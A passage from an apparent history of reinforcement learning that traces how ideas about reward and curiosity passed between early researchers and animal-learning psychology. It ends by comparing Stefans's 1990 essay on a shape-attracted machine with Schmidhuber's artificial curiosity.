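Independence is harder to establish for Bozinovski, because he worked in the same Massachusetts group as Barto and Sutton. His 1981 network evaluates an action by the emotional value of the situation it leads to. In 1983 Barto and his colleagues published a method in which a rise in predicted reward itself acts as a reward. Ideas could easily have passed between them in either direction. However, both designs resemble Minsky's secondary reinforcement, and STeLLA had used a rise in expected reward in the 1960s, so either could have been developed without the other.

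A shared source in the psychology of animal learning can explain many such resemblances. That psychology includes Edward Thorndike's "law of effect" of 1911, which holds that an action followed by a satisfying result becomes more likely. Barto (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning*, begins the history of such learning in computers with Turing's proposal of 1948. In 1954 Belmont Farley and Wesley Clark simulated a network that learned from reinforcement, and Minsky described another in his doctoral dissertation. Klopf cites both. Colby's defences came from psychoanalysis rather than animal learning, which may be one reason self-esteem is so rare among later rewards.

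Reinforcement learning researchers adopted psychologists' ideas about learning well before they took much interest in motivation. The mathematics of reinforcement learning assumes that a reward signal exists. Barto considers this an advantage, because theorists could make progress without deciding where the signal came from. But the theory therefore did not explain why an animal might find a puzzle rewarding. To address that question, Barto returned to older psychological theories that "seem most closely related" to the new methods. The phrase describes a resemblance and does not establish whether the methods' inventors had read the psychologists.

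Some resemblances appear only in hindsight. In 1990 Brian Kim Stefans, a 20-year-old poet, wrote a long letter to *Scientific American* about whether machines can think. Stefans (1990), in *The Language of Shapes*, imagines a machine with an irrational attraction to certain shapes. If one of them is a circle, the machine will find an oval beautiful, and its thinking will move in that direction. An introduction written for the 2026 reissue compares this attraction with Schmidhuber's artificial curiosity and calls the two "the same machine", while conceding that the essay contains "no mathematics, no mechanism". (The introduction bears the name Kristen M. Fabians, an anagram of Brian Kim Stefans, so the comparison may be his own.)

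The two machines would soon behave differently. Schmidhuber's agent would stop seeking out circles once it had learned to predict them, but Stefans's machine would continue, because it seeks out whatever resembles the shapes in its library, regardless of how much it has learned about them.
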